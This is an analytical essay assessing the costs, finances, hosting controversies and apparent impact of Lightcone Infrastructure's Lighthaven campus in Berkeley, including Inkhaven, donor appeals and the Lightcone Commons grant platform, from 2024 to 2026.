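Lighthaven can only help LessWrong readers who come to Berkeley, and almost none do. LessWrong had about 4.2 million users in 2025, while LessOnline, Lightcone's annual conference for bloggers and their readers, drew just over 600 people. The nooks make it likely that a visitor will talk a lot, but she also has to talk to people who can improve her thinking, and to disagree with them when she thinks they are wrong. Habryka worried in 2022 that Berkeley's status hierarchy made this hard, and the nooks don't remove that hierarchy.

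Then someone from Lightcone has to notice Anna. The core team is about eight people, and they see most visitors for a weekend. In that time they can observe how well she talks, which is related to how well she does research but isn't the same thing. A fellowship of several weeks gives them much better information, but an outside programme has already done most of the selection.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one in 20 of those 600 visitors goes on to a fellowship, one in ten of the fellows comes back for a few months, and one in three of those stays. The campus would then gain one resident a year. The true rates could easily be several times higher or lower. Either way, the value of the second step would depend on a handful of people, so it matters a lot whether Lightcone picks the right ones.

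If Anna stays, she becomes a contributor in 2028 or 2029 by Habryka's estimate. In the same appeal, he wrote that AGI seemed to be coming "uncomfortably fast". I think this delay is the weakest part of the plan, because if he is right about AGI, many of the people who need three or four years to become contributors may do so too late to matter. The campus would then do most of its good through visitors who are already experienced, and for them the first step matters much more than the second.

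Finally, her work has to be something she wouldn't have done otherwise. Habryka's estimate of three to four years is based on people who did become contributors, and people so committed might have managed it over video calls from Toronto. People can already learn the basics by reading the Alignment Forum. Original work takes much more than that, but we can't tell from Habryka's estimate how much of the rest requires a campus.

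At least one real visitor resembles Anna. A donor wrote in December 2025 that he had got the beginnings of an idea in a Lighthaven nook and gathered friends in another room to develop it. After a podcast appearance, he turned it into his first LessWrong post and then into talks at three conferences. He had spent two weeks on the campus that year. He would not claim that the place had made him more productive, because he was exhausted, behind on his chores, and teased by his coworkers about how much time he spent in Berkeley. This is only one grateful donor's account, but he describes the mechanism working roughly as Habryka designed it, and in under a year.

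### Whom Lightcone hosts

Lightcone runs very few of the events itself. In 2025 it organised LessOnline and Inkhaven, a month-long residency for bloggers, and outside organisations put on almost everything else. MATS, formerly SERI MATS, comes twice a year. The campus has also hosted ILIAD, a conference on the mathematics of alignment; the Progress Conference, whose attendees mostly want faster technological and economic progress; and Manifest, a festival for people interested in prediction markets, where users bet on future events.

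When Lightcone opened the campus for bookings in September 2023, it offered large discounts, sometimes the whole price, to groups it thought were making the world better. Other groups would pay enough to help cover the running costs. One of Habryka's colleagues said he was happy to trade with nearly anyone "regardless of worldview", and that agreement mostly affected whom Lightcone would subsidise. Under this policy, accepting a booking doesn't mean endorsing the group. But in the first step of the plan, Lightcone claims credit for making events better, and the nooks, if they work, improve every group's event. Lightcone therefore can't take credit for the events it likes while treating the others as neutral commerce.

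Mikhail Samin (2025) objected to Lightcone's rental policy in *Reasons against donating to Lightcone Infrastructure*. He published the post on 2 November 2025, while taking part in Inkhaven, and later retitled it *Sharing information about Lightcone Infrastructure*. Lighthaven had hosted an event where Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke. When Samin asked about it, Habryka said that Lightcone would also rent the venue to AI companies recruiting people to make AI more capable, perhaps at a higher price. Samin argued that donors had paid for a place that helps humanity survive, and said that some of his friends regretted giving once they learned of the policy. He wrote that he wouldn't donate to a very nice Marriott either if it hosted such events.

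Habryka confirmed the policy but said that everything depended on the size of the surcharge. It might be three or four times the usual cost of such an event, or more, and might cover a large fraction of Lightcone's running costs for many months. He argued that at a high enough price the companies would almost certainly lose more than they gained, so even someone opposed in principle to helping them should welcome the deal.

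These two descriptions of the surcharge don't fit together very well. At the 2023 list price of $100 to $250 per person per day, a one-day event for 100 people costs $10,000 to $25,000. Four times that is at most $100,000, which would cover about ten days of Lighthaven's 2025 spending. An AI company that hired one good researcher at the event would consider that price a bargain. To cover many months of spending, Lightcone would have to charge something like a million dollars, and then hardly anyone would book.

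The argument also has a gap, because a company that accepts the price presumably expects to gain more than it pays, and it can judge this better than Lightcone can. The deal can still be good for the world, but only if Lightcone does more good with the money than the recruits do harm. It is reasonable to believe this, but doing so depends on trusting Lightcone's judgement, which Samin had stopped doing.

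I think the objection is much stronger against recruiting events than against Altman's appearance. In 2021, Habryka hoped a campus would build three capacities, one of which was high-stakes negotiation, and people worried about AI can't negotiate with AI companies they refuse to meet. A talk by the head of OpenAI to a partly hostile audience seems like an easy way to begin.

LessWrong's readers voted Samin's post down to a score of −60. Much of the post concerned a private quarrel about whether Habryka should have promised not to use some information against a third party, so the score is weak evidence of what readers thought of the hosting policy. Samin later added that Lightcone had banned him from Lighthaven and put his name on a list it shares with event organisers. He contrasted his ban with the treatment of a prominent advocate of racing ahead with AI, who, he said, misrepresents the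 community in bad faith and still comes to events there. A venue may have good reasons to exclude someone it can't work with. But Habryka has said he wants a culture in which people don't hold back criticism for fear of the consequences, and seeing Samin on the list may make other critics hold back.

The earlier dispute was about Manifest, a conference that Lightcone hosted. In June 2024 the Guardian criticised both over speakers it linked to eugenics and scientific racism. The newspaper's description of Lighthaven as a walled, surveilled compound became a running joke. Habryka told McKenzie that the phrase was technically accurate, since the campus has walls, security cameras and more than one building. He attributed it to the New York Times, and McKenzie corrected him. *Every Bay Area "Walled Compound"*, a satire by a supporter, davekasten, mocks the journalists' fact-checking.

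The jokes address only the compound, not the speakers. Lightcone's better defence is its 2023 policy, under which Manifest's organisers chose the speakers and Lightcone rented the organisers the rooms. Habryka is also wary of excluding people because others find them disreputable, which seems right to me as far as it goes. But the guest list also affects who stays away. If some promising researchers avoid Lighthaven because of whom they might meet there, Lightcone would never get a chance to pick them, and nobody on the campus would know.

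## What the campus costs and what it has produced, 2024 to 2026

By 2025, paying guests covered almost nine-tenths of what Lighthaven cost to run. When Habryka designed the campus, he expected them to cover much less and thought he would need about $1 million a year from donors. The table compares his forecasts with what happened, in millions of dollars. The figures through the 2025 forecast come from Lightcone Infrastructure's November 2024 appeal, and the last row comes from its appeal a year later.

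| | Revenue | Running costs | Interest | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024, forecast | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 2024, actual | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 2025, forecast in late 2024 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2025, actual | 3.2 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Revenue beat the forecast in both years. From 2024 to 2025 it rose by $1.4 million, but running costs rose by $1 million, so Lightcone kept only about 30 cents of each extra dollar. Some of the spending went on improvements that should last. Still, Habryka expected revenue to grow by only $100,000 to $200,000 in 2026, which at the same rate would shrink the shortfall by $30,000 to $60,000. The property tax exemption Lightcone has applied for would save much more, around $300,000 a year, and Lightcone would also get back the tax it paid while waiting for a decision.

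Lightcone owes interest every year on the loan that paid for the hotel. It postponed the 2024 payment and made it in 2025 out of donations, in addition to that year's payment.

MATS, the training programme for alignment researchers, accounted for more than a third of the revenue. It paid about $1.2 million in 2025 and used the campus for five months, then decided to hold its next summer programme in a space of its own. Habryka expects this to raise revenue in the long run, because MATS pays less per day than almost any other customer. But in 2023 his best-supported reason for keeping the hotel was that newcomers learn alignment much faster with mentors in the room, and MATS is the programme that most clearly brings the two together. Replacing MATS with higher-paying conferences would improve Lighthaven's finances but weaken the case for donating to it.

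### Whether the bookings are worth their cost

Habryka's main estimate of Lighthaven's value comes from how Lightcone sets prices. Lightcone asks an organisation it already knows for the highest price at which it would still prefer Lighthaven to its next best option. Lightcone then estimates the extra cost of hosting the event, or marginal cost, and charges the midpoint between the two. In 2024, organisers on average valued their events at about twice the marginal cost. At that ratio, an event that costs Lightcone $100 to host is worth $200 to its organiser and is priced at $150, so its value is about 1.33 times the revenue.

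In December 2025 Habryka applied the same ratio to projected event revenue of $3.1 million and got a value of about $4.12 million, which is more than the $3.6 million the campus cost. He concluded that Lighthaven is worth funding for anyone who thinks the organisations that use it are worth funding.

The figures look even better for donors. Organisers received about $1 million more in value than they paid, while donors covered a shortfall of $400,000 to $500,000. If these figures are right, each donated dollar gave organisers about two dollars of benefit.

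However, this calculation includes only the 5% interest Tallinn charges. At 10%, the low end of what Habryka thought Tallinn's money might have earned elsewhere, the campus would cost $4.6 million a year, more than the bookings are worth. Someone deciding whether to donate now can reasonably ignore this higher figure, since Tallinn has already lent the money, but it matters for judging whether buying the hotel was a good idea or whether anyone should buy another.

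The ratio also depends on organisers answering honestly. Every extra dollar of value they report raises their price by 50 cents, so they have a reason to understate it, and Habryka says many of them revised their valuations upwards after the event. But he has for years helped decide grants at the Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for a lot of AI safety work, so organisers who may need a grant from it have a reason to be generous to him. The estimate has a fair margin for error, because organisers need to value their events at only 1.4 times the marginal cost for the total to reach $3.6 million.

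Extending the ratio to every customer is riskier because it comes from organisations that already had a relationship with Lightcone. A company paying full price may have found another hotel nearly as good. If half the revenue came from customers who got only as much value as they paid for, the total value would fall to about $3.6 million and the campus would barely be worth its cost. Habryka also reused the 2024 ratio for 2025, although he had said he expected to raise prices, which would leave organisers with less surplus per dollar.

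Even if the ratio is right, it measures what organisers would pay, and much of their money also comes from donors. A well-funded group can pay a lot for a conference that achieves nothing. Habryka acknowledges this by limiting his conclusion to people who already value the groups he hosts. But he also thinks the wider community may do as much harm as good, so most of the uncertainty about Lighthaven is about the value of those groups, which he assumes. The estimate also leaves out the second step of his plan, the residents, whose work could be worth far more or less than the bookings.

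### Ratings and conversations

By late 2024, Lighthaven had an average rating of 9.4 out of 10 and a median of 10 at the conferences where Lightcone managed to include a question about the venue. Every annual conference held there wanted to come back. LessOnline in 2025 was the campus's biggest event up to then, with about 600 attendees. The 360 who filled in the feedback form gave the venue 9.1 and the event 8.5. LessOnline had barely broken even in 2024, but in 2025 it made a profit of $50,000 to $100,000 and took about half as much of the core team's time.

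These ratings are good evidence that Lightcone built a pleasant venue, and they fit the claim that its design helps people talk. They are much weaker evidence that it helps people think, because people can enjoy a weekend among friends without changing their minds about anything, and most visitors to Lighthaven already like this kind of company. Habryka doesn't cite a better test, such as asking visitors to Lighthaven and to an ordinary hotel how many strangers they had a long conversation with, then asking six months later what came of those conversations.

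Habryka guesses that "a solid 1%" of the 1,000 most important conversations in the Bay Area in the past year, or ten, took place at Lighthaven events. If donors spent $400,000 on the campus that year, they paid about $40,000 per conversation, which is cheap if even one conversation changed how a company trains its models. But he doesn't list the conversations, presumably because many were private. People important enough to have them could also often have met elsewhere in the Bay Area.

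### Inkhaven

Inkhaven gives better evidence, because the writing is public. In November 2025, 41 writers lived at Lighthaven and had to publish a blog post every day. They paid $2,000 to $4,000 each, though around half needed financial help, and sponsors added about $75,000. Habryka estimates that the month cost Lightcone about $50,000, or $1,200 per writer, mostly in forgone rent. He calls Inkhaven the first programme that really benefited from Lightcone running both a publishing platform and a physical space. This is striking because the campus had been open for two years, and he had justified it partly by what it would do for LessWrong.

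Inkhaven's writers wrote 212 of the 748 posts on LessWrong that month. Their posts averaged 50 karma (the score from readers' votes), compared with 27.8 for the others. They wrote 11 of the month's 20 highest-scoring posts.

An Inkhaven post was about three times as likely as another post to reach the top 20. Of the 212 Inkhaven posts, 11 did (5.2%), compared with nine of the other 536 (1.7%). Habryka understated the difference when he took Inkhaven posts to be about twice as likely. Inkhaven's writers had 55% of the top 20 and 28% of all posts, but that ratio compares their posts with the average for all posts, including their own.

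Much of this gap could come from selection. People who pay to spend a month writing are more motivated than the average LessWrong user, and some of them already had an audience. They also seem to have chosen which posts to put on LessWrong. If all 41 published every day, they wrote about 1,230 posts, and only one in six appeared there. If they chose their best, almost any group of writers would look good when compared this way with everything other users submitted.

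Another problem is that the writers, who lived together and discussed each other's drafts, could vote on each other's posts. LessWrong gives some users' votes more weight than others', so a dozen friendly housemates could easily account for the gap of 22 points. Nothing suggests that they agreed to vote for each other. It would have been enough for them to read their friends' posts more often than strangers' and like them.

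One reader thought the site had become much livelier. He had found September's top posts uninspired and "corporate", with most of the interesting discussion in short comments, and said Inkhaven had brought that discussion back to full posts. This is some evidence that the writing improved and didn't just get more votes, although he was judging the range of topics more than whether the posts were right. The theory of change also depends on the improvement lasting, which could be checked by comparing what the same people wrote before and after their month at Lighthaven.

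Habryka had allowed two to three years for this test. About a year in, he wrote that he had little new evidence on whether LessWrong was causing intellectual progress. He thought people had produced a lot of good work there during 2025, but doubted that it would convince anyone who was still unconvinced after the previous decade.

### What funders and reviewers think

Habryka says that nearly everyone who has seriously evaluated Lightcone considers it highly cost-effective. This is easier to support for LessWrong than for Lighthaven.

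In 2023 Open Philanthropy surveyed about 350 people who it thought were doing promising work on global catastrophic risks, and asked what had influenced them most. In the results Lightcone Infrastructure published, LessWrong had about 40 mentions, not counting Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing, and Lightcone's other work had about 15. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours had 125. Habryka divided the mentions by each organisation's budget and found 6.8 mentions per million dollars for Lightcone and 6.4 for 80,000 Hours, though he called this an abuse of numbers. The survey covered 2020 to early 2023 and Lighthaven opened in September 2023, so the 15 mentions must be for earlier work such as the Lightcone Offices.

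Open Philanthropy's grants show the same preference. *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* reports that Open Philanthropy had previously recommended $4.5 million over two years for work that included both the Offices and LessWrong. In 2023 it recommended another $2.96 million, with $2.59 million of that for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects. The remaining $370,000 was an "exit grant", a funder's final payment, for all of Lightcone's other work.

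Habryka attributes the loss of this funder to Dustin Moskovitz's concern about his reputation. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, provided most of Open Philanthropy's money through his foundation, Good Ventures. In the podcast episode *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, Habryka said that this concern grew around mid-2023 or early 2024 and limited what Open Philanthropy's staff could fund. The hosts warned that the episode was one-sided. The exit grant dates from about the same time, so it's hard to tell whether it reflected this concern or doubts about the campus.

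Eli Rose, who worked on several of the grants at Open Philanthropy, partly supported Habryka's account in late 2024. He wrote that LessWrong had been strongly positive for AI safety and that donating to Lightcone was a reasonable choice for people who share its goals. But he had no strong view on Lightcone's other projects, which include Lighthaven, and he said that Open Philanthropy, Lighthaven's largest potential institutional funder, had never decided whether it would have continued funding Lightcone. He also warned that the surveys were bad at detecting harm, partly because the people who answered them had mostly benefited.

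The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made Lightcone his first choice in his guide to charities and called Lighthaven "miles and miles away the best event venue I have ever seen". He credited its nooks and paths with making conferences there more valuable. He also declared his conflicts of interest, as he sits on the board of the Center for Applied Rationality, Lightcone's former parent organisation, publishes on LessWrong, and has known everyone involved for a long time. Scott Alexander, one of the community's most widely read bloggers, appealed for donations in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 413* and mentioned that Lightcone lets his readers hold meetups on the campus. Both bloggers know the campus well because they use it, but they are hardly independent.

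Some less enthusiastic reviewers preferred that extra money go to Lighthaven rather than LessWrong. One wished Lightcone would split up, because he would happily recommend the campus but doubted that LessWrong was better than separate blogs. Another thought LessWrong was the clearer success so far but doubted that new features would improve it, and thought Lighthaven was very likely worth expanding.

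A third reviewer raised an objection that applies to infrastructure in general. If there are ten kinds of AI safety work, each worth one point, and Lightcone makes all of them 20% better, it adds two points. If good policy work is worth five points, a donor who can recognise it should fund it directly. He made up the numbers, but his argument applies whenever a donor is confident about which work matters most. Lighthaven is a better choice for donors who lack that confidence but trust Lightcone to choose its guests well.

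### The appeal of December 2025

In December 2025 Habryka asked readers to judge much of Lightcone's work that year by how far it had helped humanity "orient to transformative AI". He thought the best way to improve the world was to help more people realise that AI would be a big deal, probably soon, and to tell decision-makers where their plans were likely to lead.

His main example was *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop, written by the AI Futures team. Lightcone built its website, which had about five million users in 2025. Habryka claimed roughly 30% of the credit for its impact, while the AI Futures team's estimates were closer to 15%. Lightcone also worked on websites for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the danger of advanced AI, and for a report about reforming the Democratic Party.

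None of these projects needed a hotel. Habryka attributes them to keeping a small team of generalists who can switch between software and construction, which is a good reason to fund the team but little evidence of the campus's value. He does list Lighthaven beside *AI 2027* and LessWrong as one of the main places where people are coming to terms with AI. But a website can reach a government official in an afternoon, while a campus takes far longer to turn readers into contributors, so the new emphasis leaves Lighthaven with a smaller role than Habryka gave a campus in 2021.

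Habryka warned in the appeal that Lightcone had less than a month's money in the bank. It needed about $2 million to continue as before, and if it could not raise or secure $1.4 million, he expected to close the organisation and start selling Lighthaven. Most of the need for money came from LessWrong and Lightcone's other projects, which had used $1.7 million of donations in 2025, about four times Lighthaven's own shortfall that year. Because one organisation ran both, Lighthaven could close over LessWrong's lack of income even though the campus nearly covered its own costs.

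Lightcone Infrastructure raised more than the minimum. By June 2026, its *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1,457,155 in gifts through one donation platform, against a goal of $2 million. Habryka received another $145,000 through a second platform, Manifund, around the end of 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had promised to add 12.5%, which would bring the total to about $1.8 million, and donors could also give shares or cryptocurrency directly. By March 2026, Lightcone was actively hiring for the first time in almost two years. One of the jobs was to help run Lighthaven, for a salary of $100,000 to $300,000, enough to use up all the revenue growth Habryka expected that year.

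### Lightcone Commons

In July 2026, Habryka announced *Lightcone Commons*, his largest new project of the year, which may matter more for the campus's finances than any of its events. It is a platform where philanthropists find projects to fund, either choosing for themselves or following the recommendations of evaluators they trust. Two funders who want to support the same project split its cost in proportion to their total budgets. Lightcone charges a 3% fee, with discounts for large funders, and the evaluators get another 2%.

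Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, with a new round every three months. Tallinn and Moskovitz were among the biggest funders. Moskovitz's foundation had stopped funding Lightcone, but he was now giving money through it. The first round's grants were final by November 2026, according to Lightcone Commons' *An end-to-end platform for ambitious philanthropy*. The announcement of Habryka's interview with the editor Wolf Tivy put the project at $35 million a quarter.

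*Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recommends the platform, for which Mowshowitz is a paid evaluator. A reader asked why an organisation always close to bankruptcy was offering to coordinate other people's giving. The fees are a good reason. Before discounts, a 3% fee on $20 million would bring in $600,000 a round, or $2.4 million a year. At $35 million a round, it would bring in $4.2 million a year. Lightcone has to pay for software, screening and payments out of this, but a fifth of the lower annual figure would cover Lighthaven's 2025 shortfall.

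The platform also makes an old conflict of interest worse. Many groups that hold events at Lighthaven depend on grants, and Habryka now personally picks most of the evaluators on a platform that may decide whether those groups get funded. He says evaluators may recommend grants to anyone, though Lightcone can refuse to send a particular grant through its own nonprofit or company. Funders can also bring their own evaluators and pay grantees directly. Even so, an organiser who hopes for money from the next round may hesitate to complain about the venue or hold a conference elsewhere. Future ratings, repeat bookings and stated willingness to pay will therefore be weaker evidence.

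On 1 December, Mowshowitz (2026) made the platform a focus of *Giving Tuesday*, his yearly advice to donors. Habryka had received a $15,000 gift for Lightcone through Manifund in mid-November but had not posted a new appeal there by 28 November.
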